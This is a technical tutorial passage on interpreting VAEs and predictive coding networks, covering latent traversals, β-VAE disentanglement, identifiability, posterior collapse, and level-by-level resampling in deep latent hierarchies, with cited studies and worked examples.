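The starting point can be a draw from the prior or the encoding of a real image. A prior draw needs no data and reflects what the model generates, but it may fall where the encoder places no real image. An encoded image avoids this problem, and comparing its reconstruction with the original shows what the model fails to reproduce. But the resulting row of images shows how one face changes, for example, and other faces may change differently. When starting from a real image, people usually use the encoder's mean, which leaves out the noise in z.

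The simplest policy is to show every latent, sorted by average KL value so that the most informative come first. Showing only the latents whose rows are easy to interpret makes a model look more interpretable than it is.

A common range for the latent is −3 to 3, which contains 99.7 percent of draws from the prior. A wide range makes the effect easier to see but uses much of the row for rare values. In a row from −3 to 3, half the width lies beyond 1.5 in either direction, where only 13 percent of draws fall. The alternative is to use the lowest and highest values the encoder produces on the dataset, although each end then depends on a single image. Small steps show whether the image changes gradually or jumps, while large steps can hide a change completely, for example if each one turns a square by 90 degrees.

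Because the other latents are held fixed, any change along the row comes from the chosen latent. The prior treats the latents as independent, so clamping one gives the same distribution as conditioning on it, unlike clamping a middle unit in a Helmholtz machine. A single row still uses only one setting of the other latents, so it shows only a small part of p(x|z_i). Redrawing the other latents for every image would give proper samples from that distribution, but it would make it hard to see which changes are due to z_i.

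Researchers can show either the decoder's mean output or pixels sampled from its output distribution. Most show the mean because it is free of noise. In a basic variational autoencoder, the pixels are independent once z is fixed, so sampling makes a blurred edge speckled rather than producing a sharp edge in a random place. The mean therefore hides little except the amount of pixel noise, which matters only if the latent controls that noise.

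### β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the KL term by a number β greater than 1, which increases the penalty for using each latent. They reasoned that a larger penalty forces the model to find an efficient code, and that if independent factors generated the data, an efficient code would give each factor its own latent. Such a code is called disentangled.

β-VAE's traversals were much easier to read at a glance than those of an ordinary variational autoencoder, though the method required tuning one extra number. On photographs of celebrities, one latent turned the head, another changed the expression, and a third changed the hairstyle. In the ordinary model, the latent that turned the head also altered the person's expression, gender and glasses. On images of chairs, β-VAE learned separate latents for rotation, width and leg style without labels, whereas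 earlier methods often required prior knowledge of the factors. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) described it as the state of the art for unsupervised work on images.

Higgins and colleagues also tested the model on 737,280 artificial images of a heart, an oval or a square, with known position, size and rotation. They generated pairs of images that shared one factor and differed at random in the rest, encoded both, and averaged the differences in each latent over many pairs. A simple linear classifier then predicted from these averages which factor the pairs shared. Its accuracy was 99.23 percent with β = 4 and 61.58 percent with the ordinary variational autoencoder. The ordinary model did worse than principal component analysis, a much older linear method that uses no neural network, which scored 84.9 percent.

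Raising β makes reconstructions blurrier, and the model may drop factors that change only a few pixels. If β is too high, the latents become entangled again because too few of them remain in use. When there are no labels, Higgins and colleagues suggest choosing β by inspecting the traversals, and on the artificial shapes this agreed closely with their score. However, if someone chooses a model because its traversals look tidy, the tidiness is no longer independent evidence that the model found the right factors.

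### Finding a shortcut in pictures of lemons

Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, used traversals to find shortcuts, features that correlate with the correct label in a dataset but are irrelevant to the task. One of their datasets, intended for training systems that inspect lemons, contains 2,533 photographs labeled "good quality", "bad quality" or "empty background". They trained a β-VAE with 10 latents and β = 3 on it, then encoded every photograph.

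The researchers ranked the latents in two ways to decide which to examine. The first ranking used the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to shift the values in one class to reproduce the distribution in another. For the second, they trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output and added up the sizes of the weights on each latent. Of the ten latents, dimension 2 ranked first by distance and second by weight.

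When Müller and colleagues varied dimension 2 from −3.75 to 3.64, its lowest and highest values in the dataset, the zoom level of the decoded images changed. Bad lemons mostly appear in close-up and good ones from further away, so a classifier could do well by judging the distance to the camera. As far as they know, nobody had noticed this before.

They then compared the 27 real photographs with the lowest values of dimension 2 to the 27 with the highest. The two groups also differed in zoom, which agrees with the traversal. The traversal shows what the decoder produces from a given value of the latent, while this check shows which photographs have that value, without using the decoder.

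The shortcut was among the top three latents on both rankings in all six datasets. The other five shortcuts were already known, including the patient's position in chest X-rays for COVID-19 and the silence at the start of speech recordings. The researchers also compared their method with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier responds to. On the celebrity photographs, where hair colour goes along with gender, the traversal made the gender shortcut obvious, while the heatmaps only highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes.

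The latents weren't perfectly disentangled. In the X-rays, the latent that changed the patient's position also changed how the lungs looked. This does little harm here, because the viewer only has to notice that the position changes. A shortcut spread over several latents would be harder to catch, because each of those latents might rank low. The method also depends on the viewer naming the change correctly, which has to be tested with user studies.

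The traversal and the real photographs together are good evidence that zoom correlates with quality in the dataset. Finding out whether a particular classifier relies on zoom would require testing that classifier, for instance on close-ups of good lemons.

### Two codes for the same images

Suppose that images differ in two independent factors, size a and brightness b, and that each has a standard normal distribution. Now define

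u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

Both u and v have a mean of 0 and a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So u and v have the same prior as a and b. A decoder that receives u and v can calculate a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2 and draw the same picture, so the two models generate the same images with the same probabilities.

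Their traversals look different. Moving u from −2 to 2 at v = 0 takes both size and brightness from −1.41 to 1.41, so the object grows and gets brighter. Moving v from −2 to 2 at u = 0 makes it grow and get darker. Someone who saw the u row might call the latent "nearness", as if the object were approaching a camera's flash. The row correctly shows what u does in that model, but not that an equally good model has separate latents for size and brightness.

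Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends far beyond this example. Any set of two or more independent continuous latents can be recoded in infinitely many ways that make every new latent depend on every old one but leave the joint distribution unchanged. If the latents are uniform, for example, one can stretch each scale until its distribution is normal, rotate, and undo the stretching. A method that uses only images can't determine which version generated them. Unsupervised disentanglement is therefore impossible without inductive biases, meaning assumptions built into the method, that fit the data.

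### How much depends on the random seed

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models to test existing methods in practice. They compared six variants of the variational autoencoder, including β-VAE, on seven datasets with known factors. For each variant, they tried six strengths of its extra penalty (set by β in β-VAE) and 50 random seeds, which determine things like the initial weights.

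On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59 percent, and the remaining 41 percent came from the seed. A good seed with a bad setting often beat a bad seed with a good setting. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) trained β-VAEs on the artificial shapes with ten seeds. The average score was 82 percent on the measure for which Higgins and colleagues had reported 99 percent, but the two studies used different network architectures.

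Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognize the good runs without labels using the reconstruction error, the KL term or the full objective. Choosing settings on one dataset and using them on another matched or beat a random choice only 59.3 percent of the time, and 54.9 percent if the disentanglement measure also changed. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the measures don't always agree on which models are disentangled.

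A latent for "size" in one trained network may therefore have no counterpart in the next, even with identical data and settings. A single convincing traversal shows only that training can produce such a latent, and retraining with several seeds is needed to see which latents recur.

### Assumptions that fix the axes

Weak supervision adds a little information about how images are related. Suppose the object in each pair of photographs has the same size but different brightness. Only b differs within a pair in the first code, while both u and v differ in the rotated code. A method that favors codes with some latents unchanged within each pair will therefore choose the first code. *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2022) reports that Locatello and others later found paired data helpful when the shared factors varied from pair to pair.

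Kleinman and colleagues study pairs that always share the same factors, such as the views from two fixed cameras. Their method separates the shared latents from the rest, but factors within the shared group may still be mixed. They also point out that red, green and blue components describe colour as well as hue, saturation and brightness do. Both descriptions give readable traversals, so we can't tell from readability which is the true one.

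The encoder of an ordinary variational autoencoder gives each latent a separate σ and can't represent correlations between latents, which is a useful inductive bias. Suppose an image determines size to within σ = 0.1 but brightness only to within 0.5. The encoder can represent this exactly with the unrotated latents a and b. With the rotated latents u and v, the uncertainties have a correlation of −0.92, and the best encoder without correlations scores 0.96 nats worse on the training objective. Training therefore favours the unrotated code, even though both codes give the same distribution of images. If the two uncertainties are equal, this penalty is zero and training favours neither code.

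Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, proves that this bias fixes the axes in linear models, apart from their order and sign, and shows that it pushes nonlinear models toward fixed axes too. The analysis excludes points where two latent directions change the image by the same amount. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) describes the decoder as separating factors by how much they affect the reconstruction. For example, moving a shape usually changes more pixels than resizing it.

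Horizontal and vertical position are hard to separate because moving a shape sideways changes about as many pixels as moving it up. In *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations*, Friede, Reimers and colleagues (2023) trained 50 variational autoencoders on images that differed only in these two factors. Even the best, fifth-best and tenth-best models had latent axes rotated away from horizontal and vertical. They got better results by restricting each latent to a set of ordered values, because the possible codes then form a grid that most rotations would break. They also proposed a score for choosing models without labels, which correlated with disentanglement on most of their datasets.

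Simon and colleagues tested the encoder's role by letting it represent correlations. One standard disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on the artificial shapes and from 0.53 to 0.18 on images of simple 3D scenes. If independent latents were all that mattered, the change should have helped, because a more flexible encoder can match the prior better.

Training may fix the axes of many current variational autoencoders less firmly than these experiments suggest. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now usually add losses that compare images by the features another network extracts, or that depend on whether a network can tell reconstructed images from real ones. These losses make the encoder's uncertainty more equal across latents. By the argument above, that should reduce the penalty for rotating the latents.

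Identifiability results state conditions under which the data determine the latents. Simon and colleagues prove that two models with the same distribution of images have the same latents, up to order and rescaling, if some technical conditions and two main ones hold. The main conditions are that each factor changes the image in a direction at right angles to the others, and that every combination of factor values is possible. The factors needn't be independent. The version of the result for independent factors instead requires that at most one be normally distributed, which rules out the example of size and brightness.

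They tested this by training 720 invertible networks on synthetic data that met the conditions. Networks trained to keep the directions at right angles came close to recovering the true factors. The others fitted the data equally well but did not recover them.

This theorem is compatible with the one by Locatello and colleagues, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. Locatello and colleagues said that some assumption was necessary, and the requirement of right angles is an assumption of that kind. It is still an open question how often real factors meet it. Consider a bright disc on a black background, with a radius of 10 pixels and an edge one pixel wide. Making it brighter changes the pixels inside, and making it larger changes those along the edge. The two sets of pixels overlap, and the directions of change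 meet at about 77 degrees. Simon and colleagues treat right angles as part of the definition of a factor, so size and brightness would not quite qualify here.

Finding factors that cause one another is harder. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) still describes finding them from unlabelled, independent samples as an open challenge.

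### Flat rows

Sometimes all the images in a row look the same. The usual reason is posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives a latent μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image because using the latent would increase the KL penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. During training, the decoder then receives only noise from that latent and learns to ignore it.

The latent's KL value, averaged over the dataset, shows whether the latent has collapsed. It is close to 0 for a collapsed latent and 1.6 nats for a latent with σ = 0.2 whose values are spread out like the prior. In *β-VAE*, KL values were highest for the informative latents and near zero for the uninformative ones. Müller and colleagues instead checked how much each latent varied across the dataset and reduced the number of latents when some varied too little.

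The data may contain a factor that the model hasn't encoded even when a latent has collapsed. Eye colour might vary across a set of portraits but change so few pixels that encoding it would add more to the KL penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error, especially with a high β. If the images in a row look the same but the latent's KL value is well above zero, the latent does carry information. Its effect may be too small to see or may appear only from other starting points. In models with several layers of latents, entire upper layers can also collapse.

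### Holes

*The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) lists density among the properties people tend to assume latent spaces have. In a dense space, every point within the distribution decodes to a sensible image. Holes violate this assumption. They are regions where the prior puts a fair amount of probability but the encoder maps no data, so the decoder was never trained on points there.

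The artificial shapes suggest how a hole can arise. Higgins and colleagues found that β-VAE used two latents for rotation, which seemed to represent the sine and cosine of the angle. Suppose the codes for a heart at different angles lie on a circle of radius 1.4, with σ = 0.2. About 22 percent of draws from the prior fall within 0.7 of the centre, but the encoder almost never puts a heart there. A traversal through the centre starts with the heart at one angle and ends with it turned by 180 degrees, and in the middle the decoder has no correct angle to draw.

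A hole shows up as a smeared, doubled or broken image, often between two good ones, or as a sudden jump. A traversal can also enter a hole when every latent has an ordinary value but the combination is unusual. Suppose the encoder's means for two latents have a correlation of 0.9. Values of 2 and −2 are ordinary for either latent, but if one is 2 and the other is −2, their difference is almost nine standard deviations from the average difference. Such correlations do occur. Locatello and colleagues found that for most methods, stronger penalties made the encoder's means more correlated, even though the values sampled from the encoder became less correlated.

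A clean image doesn't prove that the encoder maps real images to that region of the latent space. In *β-VAE*, one chair traversal included an armchair with the round base of an office chair. The decoder had combined familiar parts in a way that doesn't exist in the dataset. To find out whether real images lie near a point, one has to compare the point with the encoded dataset.

### Rows that disagree

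A latent's effect can depend on the values of the other latents. A latent that darkens the lenses of glasses will not change a face without glasses. One that rotates a shape will seem to repeat every 90 degrees for a square, but only after a full turn for a heart. Rows that vary the same latent from different starting images reveal this dependence when they show different changes, or changes of different sizes.

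Allen's definition of disentanglement partly rules this out by requiring that the rate at which a latent changes the image not depend on the values of the other latents. Higgins and colleagues showed several starting images for each latent, which gives some protection against naming a latent after an effect it has on only one of them. But a few starting images can easily miss a rare effect. If an effect appears from only 10 percent of starting images, you need 29 randomly chosen ones for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, by the calculation used earlier for rare modes.

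## Finding out which level of a deep hierarchy supplies which detail

When a model has several levels of latents, any of them might control a given feature of the image. The top level of a face model might set the pose while lower levels determine the hair, or it might not affect the face at all. Resampling one level at a time shows which features each level controls.

### Resampling below a fixed level

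The procedure uses ordinary down-passes:

1. Draw a value for the top level, zL, and hold it fixed.
2. Run the rest of the down-pass about twenty times, with new random draws at every lower level, and put the images in a row.
3. Choose one of these runs, hold both zL and zL-1 at the values they took in it, and make a second row by resampling the levels below.
4. Fix one more level for each new row, until only the pixels are still random.

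If the faces in the first row share a pose but have different hair colours, the top level fixes the pose. If hair colour stops varying in the second row, the second level supplies it. A feature can also stay constant because the model never varies it, as when every portrait has a white background. Repeating the first row with several other top-level values rules this out if the feature changes between rows.

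Working from the top down always keeps the higher levels consistent with the lower ones, because the model drew all the fixed values together. Clamping a middle unit on its own can break that consistency.

The fixed values can also come from a real image. The encoder infers all the levels, and we keep the upper ones and resample the rest. The row then shows what the upper levels encode about that image.

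### How much of the variance each level supplies

A standard formula splits the variance of a pixel x into a part that comes from the top level and a part that comes from everything below it:

Var(x) = Var(E[x|zL]) + E[Var(x|zL)]

The first term measures how much the average of x changes with the top-level value, where each average is taken over many runs that share that value. The second term is the variance among runs that share a top-level value, averaged over those values. Fixing one more level at a time splits the second term further.

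Take a model with two latents and one pixel, where N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v:

z2 ~ N(0, 1), z1 ~ N(0.6 z2, 0.64), x ~ N(z1, 0.25)

With z2 fixed, the average of x is 0.6 z2, which has a variance of 0.6² = 0.36 across values of z2. With z1 fixed as well, the average of x is z1, which has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The middle level therefore adds 0.64, and the last step adds 0.25. Of the total variance of 1.25, the top level supplies 29 percent, the middle level 51 percent and the last step 20 percent.

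Rows with few runs exaggerate the top level's share because their averages still contain noise from the lower levels. With n runs per row, the averages have a variance of 0.36 + 0.89/n instead of 0.36. Five runs would put the top level's share at 43 percent, and twenty at 32 percent. Subtracting the within-row variance divided by n from the variance of the averages corrects for this.

A level with a small share of the variance may still matter a lot to a person looking at the image. Suppose lighting shifts all 4,096 pixels of a 64 by 64 portrait up or down together, with a standard deviation of 0.1, for a total variance of about 41. Suppose also that half the portraits show a smile, which changes 40 pixels by 0.3. The smile adds only 0.9 to the variance, or about 2 percent of the total, but most people would notice it before the lighting.

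The share would even be zero for the top unit in the bars experiment, which set the orientation without changing how often any pixel was on. Applying the formula to a measured feature, such as the number of complete columns or a classifier's score for smiling, avoids both problems, but someone has to think of the right feature first.

### Why upper levels can go unused

The pixel in the example doesn't require a top level. Overall, z1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A model that drew z1 from a standard normal distribution regardless of z2 would produce the same distribution of x, but its top level's share would be zero instead of 29 percent.

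Training often produces solutions of this kind. *Disentangling to Cluster* (2019) describes the worst case, in which the bottom layer trains like an ordinary one-layer variational autoencoder and each layer's distribution stops depending on the layer above. With this posterior collapse of whole layers, the first of the rows described above would be as varied as a set of completely free samples.

In *Ladder Variational Autoencoders*, Sønderby, Raiko and colleagues (2016) split the KL penalty by layer in models trained on handwritten digits. This shows how much information about the image each layer adds to what the layer above already predicts. Their largest models had five layers, with 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 latents from bottom to top. In an ordinary model, every layer above the second had collapsed completely. Latents that became inactive early in training stayed inactive.

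Two changes to training, batch normalization and warm-up, each brought roughly one more layer into use. Batch normalization rescales the activity inside the network. Warm-up starts training with the reconstruction term alone and phases in the KL penalty, here over the first 200 of 2,000 passes through the data. This gives the upper layers time to become useful before the penalty can switch them off.

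Changing the encoder helped more. An ordinary encoder works from the bottom up, inferring z1 from the image, z2 from z1, and so on. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) explains why this tends to leave the upper levels unused. The encoder and the generative model divide the problem in incompatible ways and share no parameters, and the training signal becomes noisy as it passes through several layers of random draws.

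The ladder version first runs a deterministic pass upward, then infers the latents from the top down, the order in which the model generates them. At each level, it combines the prediction from above with the evidence from the image, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If the level above predicts 0 with a variance of 1, and the evidence from the image gives 2 with a variance of 0.25, the weights are 1 and 4, and the estimate is 1.6.

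This model used all five layers. Its bound on the log-likelihood of new digits was −85.2 nats, compared with −87.5 for the best ordinary model, which had three layers. Latents in higher layers also clustered more clearly by digit class, although training used no labels. On photographs of toys, however, no model gained from more than three layers.

### Redundant levels and overloaded ones

Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, proved that the upper levels are redundant even in a perfectly trained model. Their argument uses a chain of images. Starting from any image, one infers z1, draws a new image from z1, and repeats these two steps. In a perfect model, the encoder matches the true posterior, so each step preserves the distribution of the data. As long as the chain can reach every image, its images eventually follow that distribution, without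 any use of z2 or the levels above it. When Zhao and colleagues tried this with a three-layer model of digits, the chain's images looked about as good as those from full down-passes.

A redundant level can still contribute to what the model generates, though. In the two-latent example, z2 supplies 29 percent of the variance in a down-pass even though the chain between x and z1 works. The theorem shows that the bottom layer contains enough information to reproduce the data, but not which details each level determines when the model generates from the top.

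A second experiment in the same paper tested that directly. Zhao and colleagues wrote each latent as a mean plus scaled noise:

z_l = μ(z_{l+1}) + σ(z_{l+1}) ε_l

One experiment resampled the noise ε at a single layer while holding it fixed at all the others. In three-layer models of digits and of photographed house numbers, the top layer's noise produced almost all the variation, and the lower layers' noise made only minor local changes.

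This is nearly the opposite of what Sønderby and colleagues found in ordinary models, where the lower layers encoded most of the information. The networks differed, and Zhao and colleagues had phased in the KL penalty gradually, which favours the upper layers. The measurements also differed, which matters because a layer can have a large KL value from encoding many nats about exact pixel values, yet hardly change how the image looks. Whatever explains the disagreement, a latent's position in the hierarchy is a poor guide to what it does.

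Zhao and colleagues also argue that ordinary stacks can't easily learn the hierarchies people expect, such as objects made of parts. Each level usually has a single bell-shaped distribution given the level above. If the top level stands for "chair", the level below would need one cluster for chairs with four legs and another for chairs on a central post, and a single bell curve can't form two clusters. Adding levels can solve this, since an intermediate level could encode which cluster to use.

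Their alternative, the variational ladder autoencoder, replaces the stack with independent latents that all have the same simple prior. Despite its name, it is a different model from the ladder version above. The latents enter the decoder at different depths, so those at the top pass through more layers on their way to the image than those at the bottom. The design is based on the assumption that more abstract features take more computation to draw.

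| Images | Bottom level | Middle levels | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Stroke width | Width and tilt of the digit | Mostly which digit it is |
| House numbers | Colour scheme | Shape of the digit, then which digit it is | General layout |
| Celebrity faces | Colour of the surroundings | Skin and hair colour, then identity | Pose and general structure |

Zhao and colleagues based these descriptions on rows of generated images in which they varied one level at a time. Pose is at a higher level than identity in the face model, although many people would call identity more abstract. A "high-level" feature in this model is one that takes a lot of computation to draw, which is only loosely related to how abstract it seems.

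Because the levels are independent, the model draws a digit's width and identity separately, even though real 1s are narrow and real 0s are wide. It compensates by producing more 0s when the middle level specifies a wide digit. The same top-level value can therefore give different digits at different widths, which a row made at only one width wouldn't show.

### Very deep models

Later models kept the stack and the top-down encoder but used many more levels. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes the idea as letting big-picture latents guide finer ones. For images, the top levels are usually coarse grids with few latents, and the grids get finer toward the bottom. Each level depends on all the levels above it, so a top latent can also affect the image directly. The resampling procedure still works because it keeps every upper level fixed.

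*NVAE* (2020) used 36 groups of latents for 256 by 256 pixel images of faces, on grids from 8 by 8 to 128 by 128. Its developers balanced the KL penalties between groups for roughly the first 25,000 training steps to keep groups from becoming inactive. In a 30-group model trained on small colour photographs, only one group was inactive after training, and most of the others had similar KL values. These results show that nearly every group carries information, but not what each one encodes.

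Child (2020), in *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images*, built VAEs with more than 70 levels of latents. For faces of 256 by 256 pixels, Child inferred the latents up to a chosen resolution from an image and sampled the higher-resolution ones from the prior. The first several low-resolution levels held less than 1 percent of the latents but almost completely determined the global features of the face. The high-resolution levels filled in local detail.

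The 1 percent figure is less surprising given that coarse levels have few latents by design. An 8 by 8 grid has 64 positions, while a 256 by 256 grid has 65,536. Moving levels between resolutions gives a better indication of how the information is divided. In 48-level models of small photographs, shifting levels from low resolutions to high ones reduced the number of bits needed to describe each colour value from 3.98 to 3.95. Child suggests that global features may account for less of the information than local texture does, which fits the example of the smile and the lighting.

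Child's resampling also used a low temperature, which reduces the standard deviations of the latents drawn from the prior. This gives cleaner images but makes the lower levels look less important than they are. If we halve the standard deviation of every draw below the top in the two-latent example, the top level's share rises from 29 to 62 percent. Resampling at full temperature may give worse images, but it shows how much a model really leaves to the lower levels.

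Child also tested whether depth itself helps, apart from the extra parameters that usually come with it. Making neighbouring levels independent of one another reduces the effective depth without removing parameters. With 41 million parameters throughout, the loss fell from 4.30 bits per colour value at an effective depth of 3 to 3.95 at 48. This is good evidence that the model benefits from levels that depend on one another.

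Whether the network uses its top levels can depend on a minor design choice. It sometimes left the 1 by 1 and 4 by 4 levels unused when it enlarged its coarse grids with learned filters, but Child found no sign of this collapse when it copied each value to its neighbours instead. Two models of the same faces might therefore put the same feature at different levels just because their designs differ.

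Vafaii (2023), in *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function with Generative Modeling*, trained a compressed version of NVAE on simulated visual motion with known causes, such as the movements of the observer and of an object. These causes were easier to read out from this hierarchical model's latents than from those of a model with one level. Both kinds of model reconstructed their input well, but samples from the one-level model left out the objects completely. Good reconstructions show only that the latents can represent the objects when an encoder supplies the right values.

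Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, showed that a variational autoencoder with one layer of latents collapses when the variance of its decoder's output noise exceeds the data's variance in every direction. If the result also held for stacked layers, an upper level would collapse whenever the noise added in generating the level below had a larger variance than that level has in any direction. The top level in the two-latent example would survive, because the noise added in generating z1 has a variance of 0.64 and z1 has a variance of 1.

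Aliahmadi, Babayan and van Anders (2026), in *Entropic Auto-Encoding via Implicit Free-Energy Minimization*, attribute collapse to the explicit prior, so they remove the prior. They train a set of encoders on reconstruction error alone, and the spread of good solutions among the encoders replaces the prior. They report less collapse and, on celebrity photographs, a hierarchy that runs from an "all-human" face to the features of individuals. This suggests that a model can order features from general to specific without anyone assigning them to levels in advance.

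### Settling instead of a down-pass

A predictive coding network, in which each level predicts the activity of the level below, finds the values of its latents by gradual adjustment. Stenlund (2025), in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning*, defines the network's energy as half the sum of the squared prediction errors. If z0 is the image, this is

E = ½ Σ ||z_l − f(W_l z_{l+1})||², summed over l = 0, ..., L−1

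where W_l holds the top-down weights and f is usually a nonlinear function. To interpret an image, the network holds z0 at the pixel values, starts the latents at small random values, and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers E. Each latent between the top and the image responds to two errors. One pulls it toward the prediction from above, and the other pulls it toward a value that would better predict the level below. If the level above predicts 0.6 and the level below calls for 2, a latent that weighs the two errors equally settles at 1.3. The top level has no prediction from above, so only the error below it matters. After the latents settle, learning changes the weights slightly to reduce the remaining error.

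To generate an image, we clamp the top level and let everything else settle, including the pixels. In a purely top-down network, this gives the same result as a down-pass without noise, because each lower level is free to match its prediction exactly, which brings the energy to zero. If we clamp z2 at 1 in a network with the same means as the two-latent example, x always settles at 0.6. A down-pass with noise would give values scattered around 0.6 with a variance of 0.89.

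*Bayesian Predictive Coding* (Tschantz, Koudahl and colleagues, 2025) notes that although researchers usually justify predictive coding with probability distributions, implementations generally keep a single best estimate of each hidden state. A network that looks only for the most probable values of its latents has no random draws to repeat, so resampling it level by level would give rows of identical images.

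When we clamp a middle level or part of the image, settling can also adjust the levels above it, which a down-pass can't do. The latents above move toward values that would explain what we clamped, unlike the earthquake unit in the jumping-house example. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) points out that one can in principle clamp any part of such a network and let it fill in the rest. The same network can then complete a masked image, infer a label from an image, or produce an image from a label.

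Fontaine and Alexandre (2025), in *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex*, describe a procedure that separates the levels without random draws. They trained a network with 784 pixels, 35 middle units and 2 top units on handwritten 4s and 7s. The network first settles on an image, and the prediction from its middle units is the reconstruction. Then they hold the top units at the values they reached, remove the image's influence, and let the middle units settle again. They call the new prediction a replay, and it can contain only what the top units recorded about the image. Any detail in the reconstruction that is missing from the replay must have come from the middle level.

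They also tested how well the network had memorized individual training images by giving it the top half of one and having it fill in the bottom half. A network trained on only 64 images could recall them. One trained on all 10,097 reconstructed whole images well but was worse at recall, and its completions seemed to reflect what 4s and 7s generally look like. A completion that looks like a memory of one example may therefore show what is typical of the training data instead.

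### Networks that classify, draw, or do both

*Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) argues that predictive coding networks must preserve enough information to reconstruct their input, whereas feedforward classifiers can discard it. Whether this is true depends on the direction of prediction. A discriminative predictive coding network predicts upward, from the image to the label, and has no top-down predictions.

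Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Bidirectional predictive coding*, compared the two directions and a network that combines them. The bidirectional network minimizes both kinds of error at once:

E = (α_gen/2) Σ ||top-down errors||² + (α_disc/2) Σ ||bottom-up errors||²

Both sums involve the same latents, and the constants α set the sums' relative weight. The comparison also included a hybrid network, which uses bottom-up predictions only to choose starting values and then settles using top-down errors alone.

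Each network had 784 pixels, two hidden levels of 256 units and 10 label units. Oliviers and colleagues trained the networks on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, with the image clamped at the bottom and its label at the top. To classify a new image, they clamped only the image, ran 100 settling steps and took the most active label unit as its class. To generate an image, they clamped a label, ran 100 steps and read the pixels. The networks with top-down predictions started from a noise-free top-down pass, and the discriminative one started with its pixels at zero.

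They scored each generated image by its root-mean-square difference from the average of all test images in the class, with pixel values running from −1 to 1. The table gives the means over five random seeds.

| Network | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, clothing | Image error, digits | Image error, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 98.4% | 89.7% | 0.313 | 0.333 |
| Generative | 83.5% | 77.0% | 0.020 | 0.014 |
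| Hybrid | 86.2% | 80.3% | 0.061 | 0.048 |
| Bidirectional | 98.1% | 89.2% | 0.058 | 0.042 |

The discriminative network classified best, but its images had almost no features of the class. The generative network generated the class averages most accurately but classified worst. The bidirectional network came within half a percentage point of the best accuracy on both datasets and produced clear images. Its image error was about three times the generative network's, though Oliviers and colleagues call the two similar. Both errors were far below the discriminative network's.

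The discriminative network fails to generate realistic images because very many images satisfy its upward predictions for a given label. Settling finds one of them, and the energy does not favour images that could occur in reality. Activation maximization has the same weakness. A nonsensical image from this network therefore doesn't show that its label units work badly.

Balancing the bidirectional network's two kinds of error took care, because on test images a typical generative network had an energy of about 50 and a discriminative one had about 0.1. Unless the bottom-up errors get much more weight, the top-down errors dominate and the bidirectional network classifies nearly as poorly as a generative one.

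The image errors measure distance from the class average, which is a single blurred picture, so a network gets a perfect score by drawing that picture every time. Suppose real 4s differ from their average by a root mean square of 0.4. A network that drew a different, realistic 4 on each run would have an error of about 0.4, worse than the discriminative network's 0.313. The test shows that a label produces images of the right class, but it favors networks that leave out the variety within the class.

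In another experiment, Oliviers and colleagues added 30 free units to the 10 label units at the top level. They had the network infer the free units from an image, then clamped all 40 units and generated images from them. The bidirectional network now generated 4s in different styles, and its accuracy on digits was still 97.1 percent. Comparing these images with images generated from the label alone would show what the free units add.

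On colour photographs, the same design produced images with a grid-like pattern. The pattern came from a pooling step in the bottom-up pathway that keeps only the strongest response in each small area. Removing this step eliminated the grid, but accuracy fell from 85 to 62 percent. Someone who saw only the images might have mistaken the grid for something the latents encode.

### Getting variety out of a predictive coding network

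A network that settles to a single best answer can still give varied images if it starts from different states. Oliviers and colleagues clamped a digit label, set the pixels to random values, and let the bidirectional network settle until its energy was as low as that of the most typical tenth of real test images. They discarded the images that didn't reach that energy. They then did the same with a discriminative and a generative network that shared only their pixels.

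The bidirectional network's digits were much more realistic, with a Fréchet distance of 44 against 141 for the pair. This distance compares the quality and diversity of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. The result suggests that it helps when the two sets of predictions share their latents. But the mix of images depends on the random starts and the energy cutoff, so it doesn't show how probable each style of digit is for a given label.

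Monte Carlo predictive coding, which Oliviers and Bogacz developed with Alexander Meulemans in 2024, gets its variety by adding noise to every settling step. In its simplest form, the update is

z ← z − η ∂E/∂z + √(2η) ξ

where η is a small step size and ξ is a new draw from a standard normal distribution. Run for long enough with small steps, this process visits each state with a probability proportional to exp(−E), so it samples from the model's distribution instead of stopping at the most probable point. If we clamp z2 at 1 in the two-latent example and divide each squared error in E by its variance, x no longer stops at 0.6. It moves around 0.6 with a variance of 0.89, just as in a down-pass, and we can again measure how much each level contributes.

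When only the top level is clamped, a down-pass gives the same samples with much less computation. The noisy version is more useful when the clamped latent is in the middle of the stack, because it samples the levels above as well as those below. The resulting images are therefore conditional on that latent. But like Gibbs sampling, the noisy version can mix slowly.

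## When a separately trained decoder draws the picture

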